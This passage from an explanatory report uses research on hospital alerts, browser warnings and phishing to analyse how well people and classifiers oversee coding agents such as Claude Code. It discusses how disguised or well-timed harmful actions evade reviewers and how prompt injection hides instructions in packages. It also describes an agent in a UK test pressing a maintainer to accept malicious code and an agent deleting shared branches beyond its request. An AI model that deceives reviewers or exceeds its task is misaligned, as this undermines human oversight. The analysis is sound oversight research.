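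The fall in referrals suggests another explanation. If both rates are shares of all alerts, the share of responses that led to a referral fell from about two-thirds at the start to about a quarter at the end. Physicians may have learned that few of their patients qualified or wanted to take part, or they may have lost interest in the trial. Recruiting for research is also easier to neglect than giving a vaccination the patient needs, which could explain why responses declined here but responses to most of the new reminders in New York did not.

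The New York clinicians may also have become desensitised before the study began, because a new reminder may look much like the others to someone who sees thousands a year. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described recognising alerts by their titles, colours or layout and dismissing them without reading the rest. Some had broken the habit after making a mistake, but it tended to return. If doctors become desensitised to alerts in general, tracking each new alert separately will not reveal it.

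### Why the override rate does not measure error

Poly and colleagues reviewed studies with override rates ranging from 46% to 96%. Researchers have doctors or pharmacists review patients' records to find out how many of these overrides were mistakes. The reviewers' judgments depend heavily on the type of alert. In one of the hospital studies, they approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but only 62% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts.

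A higher override rate can go with fewer mistakes. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and that only 29% of the overrides sampled were appropriate. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 97% of kidney alerts, but experts considered 87.5% of the sampled overrides appropriate. If the samples were representative, there were about 55 wrong overrides for every 100 alerts in the outpatient clinics and about 12 in intensive care. The intensive care doctors' higher override rate was therefore not a sign of worse decisions, although the studies covered different patients and alerts and so do not show that these doctors were better.

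Park and colleagues judged both the alert and the doctor's response in 382 cases, so their results can distinguish correct overrides from harmful ones. They counted an alert as "relevant" if it suited the patient's condition and was useful to the doctor.

| Alert | Heeded | Overridden | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (28) | 13, correctly | 15, wrongly | 0 |
| Irrelevant (354) | 8, wrongly | 340, correctly | 6 |

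Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and about 96% of those overrides were correct. But they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, more than half. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this failure, because doctors made 23 clear mistakes and a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have made only 28.

In signal detection terms, the doctors' hit rate was 46% and their false alarm rate was 2%, excluding the cases the reviewers could not judge. That gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 1.0. The doctors could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well, but they needed strong evidence before changing an order. Some may not have read the alerts, which would also lower the hit rate.

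These figures are rough. Only 28 alerts were relevant, and the reviewers often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded appropriately (their agreement was 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. These alerts did not require a response, so they were easier to overlook than a permission prompt.

The study's computer log overstated how often doctors heeded alerts. It recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in at least 155 of those 182 cases, reviewers found that the doctor had gone ahead with the same prescription within 48 hours, and reclassified the response as an override. Logs of agent oversight could similarly overstate how often people block commands if a person rejects a command, the agent proposes it again, and the person then approves it.

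Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at greater risk. Poly and colleagues report that, in the same intensive care study, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This also suggests that experts who judge overrides afterwards identify real differences in risk. There is less evidence on whether a large number of alerts causes more inappropriate overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient records in which inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts were associated only with the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time.

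### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

The strongest evidence for cutting alerts comes from intensive care. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a Dutch trial in which intensive care units switched to tailored alerts at different times, in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* appears to report the results of the same trial. After the switch, doctors received alerts only for highly relevant interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations given fell by 12–14%. Doctors also monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

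This is better evidence than a lower override rate, because it concerns the drugs patients received. A hospital can lower its override rate without changing any doctor's or pharmacist's behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they responded to every remaining alert as before.

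Hospitals can also add alerts without meaning to. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides with a commercial system than with the hospital's older one. They examined 43 cases in which doctors had overridden a warning against combining two drugs and found no injuries, but a rare harm could easily not appear in so few cases.

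People do not always use alerts less when the alerts appear more often. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital reminder that appeared 1.1 times per patient before a redesign and 4.9 times afterwards. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. The redesign changed both the format and the frequency, so the new format may have offset any harm from the extra repetition.

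Poly and colleagues recommend sorting alerts into tiers. Alerts about the most serious interactions would stop the prescriber, and those about the least serious would appear without interrupting. This fits the Dutch results, though that trial tested removing less relevant alerts, not different ways of presenting them. The wider evidence is weak. Only two of the 13 randomised trials in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against bias.

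Alerts can be useful even when people dismiss many of them. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of alerts that used patients' laboratory results to warn pharmacists about unsuitable drugs and doses. Errors affected 33% of the prescriptions in the alert group and 49% in the usual-care group.

### From prescribing to permission prompts

The hospital evidence gives agent designers a good reason to remove prompts about actions that are almost never harmful. It also suggests a way to estimate how many harmful actions people approve, which an approval rate doesn't show. Experts could review a sample of the approved actions, as they did with overridden alerts.

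Removing repeated prompts is riskier when overseeing agents than when prescribing drugs. A repeated drug alert for the same patient often concerns a decision the doctor has already made. An agent can propose the same command twice with very different consequences, because the files the command affects or the instructions the agent has read may have changed in between. Skipping the second prompt would save time but could let through a command that has become harmful.

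Doctors can also dismiss many alerts correctly after a glance, because they chose the drug themselves and often know why the patient needs it. Most people who oversee agents did not choose the action they are reviewing, so they can judge much less from a glance.

Junior doctors can lack that advantage. One of the more senior ones interviewed by Newton and colleagues recalled often choosing "advice ignored" earlier in their career without really understanding why. Nurse practitioners in New York accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that the nurse practitioners may have been more willing to follow the software's advice because they had less training in pharmacology. Lack of knowledge could therefore lead people either to dismiss a warning or to defer to it. A person reviewing an unfamiliar command may be more like someone whose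 web browser warns them about an invalid security certificate than like a doctor renewing a prescription.

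## Browser warnings and phishing email

A secure website proves its identity with a certificate, which the visitor's browser checks. If the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an unknown issuer, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have made a setup mistake. The browser usually cannot distinguish these cases, so it shows a full-page warning and lets the user leave or click through to the site.

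Like a drug alert or a permission prompt, a browser warning interrupts someone in the middle of a task, but many of the people who see it cannot judge the technical problem behind it. The browser advises them to leave, whereas a permission prompt often gives no advice. A phishing email tries to trick its reader into giving away a password or opening something dangerous. Its sender deliberately makes it look harmless, which is mostly not true of the problems behind browser warnings and hospital alerts.

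### Laboratory users and real users

Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored certificate warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 experiment in which 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it. Only one participant could later recall its message. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online. Depending on the browser, 55% to 90% of them clicked through a warning to reach their bank's website. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group and found rates of 72% and 80%.

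Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did outside the laboratory. They used data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it, covering more than 25 million warnings in 2013. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

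Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, so clicking through one was nearly always a mistake. Users heeded between 77% and 93% of these warnings while they were busy with something else. Certificate warnings are harder to interpret because Akhawe and Felt could not identify the false ones. Clicking through a false warning may be the right decision, just as overriding a drug alert may be.

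The laboratory results were worse partly because the warnings were older. Some early studies tested small pop-up boxes or toolbar icons, which browser makers later replaced with full-page warnings, sometimes because of those studies. The laboratory setting also changed how people behaved. In the study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own bank passwords did.

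An experiment on agent oversight could go wrong in the same way. Participants who approve commands on a borrowed computer have no files of their own to lose, and they may think the researchers want them to finish. Such an experiment might overstate how often people approve harmful actions on their own machines.

### Why the designs differed

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users. The number of clicks required may not explain the difference. Firefox required three clicks to dismiss a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but Chrome's malware warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, and Chrome users still dismissed them more often. About 85% of the people who reached Firefox's final confirmation box confirmed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds. If so, adding "are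 you sure?" to a permission prompt would do little.

Chrome did not let users click through certificate warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so those warnings were not in the figures. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Firefox also saved a user's decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%, for the same visits. Likewise, a tool that saves a user's approvals will show a lower approval rate than one that requests approval every time, even if the AI agent does the same things.

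Chrome's repeated warnings might also have made people pay less attention to each one. The evidence comes from comparing different certificate errors within Chrome.

| Error | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Typical time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People clicked through the most common error, an unknown certificate issuer, fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. But they also note that a site with an unknown issuer produces the same warning on every visit, whereas a certificate usually expires on a site that worked normally before, so that warning is a surprise. Users may instead have learned what to expect without becoming less attentive.

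Chrome users' responses varied with the type of error, which suggests that many noticed what the warning was about. Chrome explained the error in the warning itself. Firefox explained it in a later box, and there the type of error made little difference to what people did. Few people in either browser looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the study opened "Technical Details". Designers who want people to know why an agent's command is risky should therefore put the reason in the prompt, not behind a link.

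Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Among Firefox users, those on Linux, who are probably more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. But in Chrome, Linux users clicked through only 13.9% of warnings about malicious software, compared with 23.5% for Windows users. Programmers who supervise agents may understand a warning better than most people, but may also be more confident that they can ignore it.

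### How quickly people stop looking

The browser data could not show how individuals changed as they saw more warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation directly by following people over days and weeks. An earlier experiment by the same group used brain scans of 25 people and found that activity in visual areas fell less when a warning kept changing its appearance. But it lasted only one session, so it could not show whether attention recovered later or whether people would learn to ignore the changing warnings too.

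For the new study, 15 people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by shaking or growing as they appeared. An eye tracker counted how many times their gaze settled on a point in each image.

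The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. According to the study's estimates, people lost about 0.25 fixations each time they saw a warning again on the same day, or roughly 0.76 by the fourth viewing, and regained about 0.37, around half the loss, by the next morning. Brain activity also recovered between the earlier days, but the researchers detected no significant recovery on the fifth.

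Changing the warnings slowed the decline by about a third, from 0.31 fixations per repetition to 0.20. It did not increase the overnight recovery. Someone who recognises a warning may need less time to respond to it correctly, so looking less is not necessarily a failure.

Vance and colleagues therefore measured what people did in a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had checked that the students knew which four were risky.

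Students in both groups initially rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, or about 71 in total. This is a large decline after so few warnings, though it is slower than the decline in Turan's simulated reviewer, which catches only 20% of dangerous actions after 65 reviews.

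Of all the studies of warnings, this one has the task most similar to approving an agent's actions. The students approved or rejected requests at their own pace, and rejecting one meant extra work because they had to find another app. The researchers also knew which requests the students should have rejected, which avoids a problem with the hospital data.

Habituation may not be the only reason the students stopped reading. Nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger was not real. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the group with changing designs either, yet its performance fell much less. That is good evidence that repeating the same design caused much of the loss. The 11-point fall in the group with changing designs could still have come from learned expectations or from boredom with the assignment.

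The analysis covered only warnings that contained a risky permission, so it cannot show whether the students also rejected fewer safe apps. It therefore cannot distinguish students who had stopped reading from students who had decided to tolerate more risk. Risky permissions appeared in 37% of the warnings, far more often than most agents are likely to propose harmful actions.

The field experiment offers weaker evidence than the scanner study that a day's rest helps. The odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, but the result was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. Breaks also did not prevent the decline over three weeks. Someone who reviews an agent every working day might be a little more attentive each morning than the previous afternoon, but still get worse from week to week.

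Other experiments that Vance and colleagues summarise show that habit can make people miss new information. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. When an AI agent asks for permission, the text of the prompt may be the only sign that the fortieth request differs from the previous 39.

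Harmless messages can also make people less attentive to dangerous ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the difference. Making the warnings look different from the notifications, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the effect. An agent's request to delete a database should therefore look different from its request to run a routine test, and people should have to answer it with a different keystroke.

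### When email attacks are rare

The warnings discussed so far flagged something for the user to consider, but email readers have to notice a phishing attack themselves among ordinary messages, much as a reviewer has to notice a harmful command when an agent asks permission for everything.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare, as they miss rare weapons in baggage. Participants did simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of prevalence:

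accuracy ≈ a + b log(prevalence)

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. Under this formula, reducing attacks from one email in 100 to one in 1,000 lowers accuracy by the same amount as reducing them from one in 10 to one in 100. The lowest attack rate in the experiment was 1%, at which each participant received only three attacks, so extending the formula to much rarer events is speculative.

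Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because software that blocks more attacks makes people worse at catching those that remain. The software can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Suppose a filter cuts the attacks in every 1,000 emails from 200 to 10, and the share that people miss rises from 10% to 50%. Five attacks would then succeed instead of 20. But a hit rate measured without the filter would overstate how well people do once it is running. Designers of agents could likewise overestimate reviewers if they test them on a set full of dangerous commands.

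### What training changes

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this practice on 19,789 employees of a large health organisation in San Diego. The organisation randomly assigned the employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page. It then sent them about one fake email a month for eight months.

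On average, trained employees clicked phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for the least effective to 30.8% for the most effective. For that most effective email, the rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. Ho and colleagues also found no association between how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

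The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the value of such training hotly debated. An earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues discuss, found no benefit and some evidence of harm.

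Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, about 65% would have done so. Some employees were therefore more vulnerable than others, but the problem was widespread, and an employee who ignored one email could easily click on the next.

People who don't click also haven't necessarily detected the attack, because many may never have read the email. In *Phish Out of Water*, a study of more than 50,000 Walmart employees by Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), 7.2% clicked on the fake email and 16.8% reported it, so at least 76% did neither. This is often good enough for email, because a message that nobody acts on usually does no harm, and one person's report can help protect everyone else. With agents, doing nothing is safe only if the agent has to wait for permission.

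### How an adversary changes the hit rate

A hit rate from a test is an average over the harmful items that happened to be in it:

average hit rate = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

Each w is the share of harmful items of one kind, and each H is the hit rate for that kind. The average is a fair guide to the future overall hit rate if harmful items keep arriving in the same proportions. But an attacker can choose to send only the kind that people are worst at catching, and then the lowest H is a better guide.

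In the San Diego results, employees clicked an average of about 12.7% of the time across all the emails sent. If an attacker emailed five employees who decided independently, the chance that at least one would click was 49% at the average rate and 84% with the most effective email. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* draws on earlier research to predict that similarity to ordinary email is a key influence on whether people notice an attack. An attacker can control that similarity within limits, much as the airport's covert testers controlled how well they hid an item.

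Attackers also gain from acting when the reviewer is least attentive. Take the hypothetical reviewer from the introduction to signal detection, who has a d′ of 2 and catches 84% of harmful items. Suppose an attacker disguises an action so that the impression it makes is, on average, halfway between those of harmless and harmful items, and that the reviewer's criterion rises by half a unit during the day.

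| Reviewer | Hit rate, ordinary harmful action | Hit rate, disguised action |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 50% |
| Stricter, later in the day | 69% | 31% |

The hit rate would be 84% in a test that used ordinary harmful actions and fresh reviewers, but only 31% against an attacker who submitted a disguised harmful action late in the day. This can happen even when the reviewer is skilled and the test is sound.

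In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its cyber tests had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer refused. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the Institute had disabled some safety filters, so the case does not represent normal use. One refusal is also too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers catch such code.

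Human review can still be useful against an adversary. A harmful action has to do damage, which limits how ordinary it can look, and a failed attempt may alert the reviewer or lead someone to shut the agent down. Many harmful actions may also be mistakes by an agent that is trying to do what its user wants. Nobody chooses or times these mistakes to escape notice, so an average hit rate is a reasonable guide to how often reviewers will catch them, provided the test includes the kinds of mistakes agents actually make.

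## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its manual mode, the default until August 2026, it asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. Anthropic has published how often users approve these prompts and has tested people by replacing one prompt with a dangerous command.

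### What the approval rate leaves open

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A 3% rejection rate would prove that users had missed something only if more than 3% of prompts deserved rejection, and Anthropic does not report that share. If the share was 3% or less, users might have caught every prompt that deserved rejection or none of them.

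Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything. But plans may need changing more often than single commands do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. About 65% said they did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is likely to show up in a plan. So the gap between 39% for plans and 3% for single commands could reflect how often each is wrong, as well as how closely people look.

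The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped seeing prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 48% of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets the agent run almost any command without asking. These settings change which prompts people see, so the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret.

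In surveys, many developers admit to approving requests without much thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

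### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

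The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is

13.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) = 13.6% ± 2.1%

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. This interval covers only the luck of which testers took part. If the researchers used just a few different commands, another set could have given a quite different result, and Anthropic does not say how many they used.

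The study avoids several problems with the evidence from hospitals and browsers. The researchers knew the right answer in every case. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test did not teach people to expect danger.

A more serious weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might have caught more on their own computers, as might the people who clicked through browser warnings in the laboratory.

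They might also have caught less if the danger had been better hidden. The planted command replaced the agent's actual request, so it may have looked out of place. Real mistakes often resemble the task the user asked for. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Someone who had just asked for a clean-up could easily approve that.

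Some prompts also give even an attentive person too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Missing information is unlikely to explain most of the testers' misses, since Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous. In ordinary use, though, it would limit how much reading prompts more closely could help.

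Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so the hit rate does not show that they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would, on average, have had the same hit rate. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did measure both kinds of error. In one part of the experiment, 34 people who did not work in software approved or rejected all 18 actions of a simulated assistant handling email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Counting the 5.9%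 of required actions they blocked as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8.

Yan's participants caught more than four times as large a share as Anthropic's testers did, but they read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions each, 39% of which involved unwanted actions. It is unclear from the experiment how much each difference mattered. Some of the unwanted actions were also so harmless that people might reasonably have accepted them. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result is evidence against treating 13.6% as a general limit on how well people can review an agent.

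### Why hits fell later in the session

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is in the same direction as the fall in detections in Mackworth's experiments and habituation to repeated dialog boxes. But Turan's simulated reviewer never catches fewer than 20%, and the testers were below that minimum from the start, so most of their misses would have occurred even without a decline.

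The 5% is less certain than the overall 13.6%, because Anthropic does not report how many testers the figure is based on. If there were 100 testers, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%.

Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the study compared different people at different points and did not track whether any one person got worse. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers placed the command at random. Even if they did, only testers who reached 50 prompts could see a dangerous command after that point, and they may have been the ones who clicked through prompts quickly. Suppose that 80% of testers were careful and caught 20% of dangerous commands, while the other 20% were hurried and caught 5%. Early in the session, the average catch rate would be 17%. If only the hurried testers reached 50 prompts, the average would then fall to 5%, even though no individual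 tester's catch rate had changed.

If individual testers did get worse, they may have adopted a stricter criterion, stopped reading some prompts or lost sensitivity. The missing false alarm rate would help to distinguish these. As an assumption, suppose that early in the session testers rejected 3% of safe prompts, the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject. Their sensitivity would then be

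d′ = z(17%) − z(3%) = −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93

Now suppose that after 50 prompts they rejected only about 0.5% of safe ones:

d′ = z(5%) − z(0.5%) = −1.65 + 2.58 = 0.93

On these assumptions the whole fall in hits is a criterion shift. Sensitivity is unchanged, but c has risen from 1.4 to 2.1.

The explanation depends on how often we assume testers rejected safe prompts. If the only change was that they read fewer prompts, these false alarms would have fallen in proportion to hits, to about 0.9%. If they still rejected 3% of safe prompts, they would have become worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

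| Late in the session | H | F (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Fewer prompts read | 5% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Lost sensitivity | 5% | 3.0% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Researchers could detect the difference between 0.5% and 0.9% with a few thousand safe prompts. The testers must have answered many thousands in total, so if the vendor recorded those answers, Anthropic may already have the data it needs.

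### Giving the decision to a classifier

Anthropic's alternative to manual approval is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic designed the classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations could not lead it to approve something. In the March 2026 version, a fast filter first allowed or flagged an action, and the model reasoned more carefully only about flagged actions. File reads and edits inside the project skipped the classifier.

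Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands the testers had seen, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published totals imply the following overlap.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The gap is probably too large for the artificial setting to explain all of it. Even if the testers had caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would have caught only 54%. But the comparison covers only dangerous commands, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe ones in this study. In separate tests in March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 taken by Anthropic's staff.

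How much the classifier catches also depends on the test. The March version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that made the user's intention clear but left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. Yan notes that the automated systems in this test let some unauthorised actions through.

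Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade each one for harm. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the testers' results because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for "sensitive work" and unfamiliar code, where a mistake could do more harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

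On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. It later extended the default to other customers who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

The programmer Simon Willison supports the move. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that this one would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one of his examples, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running its tests, which would look like a normal part of the job. None of the 720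 attacks in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

### What people still review

People now see far fewer prompts. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It still asks before taking actions that the user or organisation has marked for approval, and before running commands that would delete critical folders.

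The remaining decisions should involve a larger share of harmful actions. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions reaching the classifier are harmful, and it blocks 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. It would block 89 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so 18% of blocked actions would be harmful, compared with 0.1% of all actions. An email filter instead makes attacks rarer among the messages people read. If people miss harmful actions mainly because they are rare, a reviewer who sees only blocked actions should do better than one who sees every action.

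Removing safe prompts did not noticeably improve people's judgement in Yan's experiment. One version of the task had a model approve eight of the 18 actions automatically and send participants the other ten, which included all seven unwanted actions. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% when people reviewed all 18 actions. However, even 18 prompts may have been too few to wear anyone down.

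It therefore matters whether a person can overrule the classifier. If Anthropic's testers had been able to approve commands that the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, only the 137 commands (13%) that both the tester and the classifier rejected would have been stopped. If a rejection from either had been enough, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. The testers would probably have been more careful if they had known about the block, but turning every block into another permission prompt could still remove much of the protection the classifier provides. Anthropic does not let users approve some blocked actions within auto mode, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service.

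Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks carries a similar risk. Prompts may reappear late in a long session, when the user has not been following the agent's work and has little context for judging them.

The actions the classifier allows go ahead without anyone having to review them first. In the example above, these would include 11 harmful actions among about 99,500, or roughly one in 9,000. Harmful actions would be nine times rarer for someone checking the logs of these actions afterwards than for a reviewer who saw every prompt. Few developers seem to check, since only 20% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

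Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For more routine work, the companies it describes let agents run for hours. Their engineers are still responsible for catching the agents' mistakes, but they do so by reading a plan before the work starts or a large set of changes after it ends.

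## Reviewing code, plans and long agent runs

Programmers reviewed one another's changes long before they supervised agents. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which often covers several files, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. Like mammogram readers, reviewers work at their own pace and can look again. But code can look ordinary and still do the wrong thing, so the reviewer has to work out what it does and compare that with what it should do.

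### The first file and the last

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, and most reviewers read them in that order. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after adjustment for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

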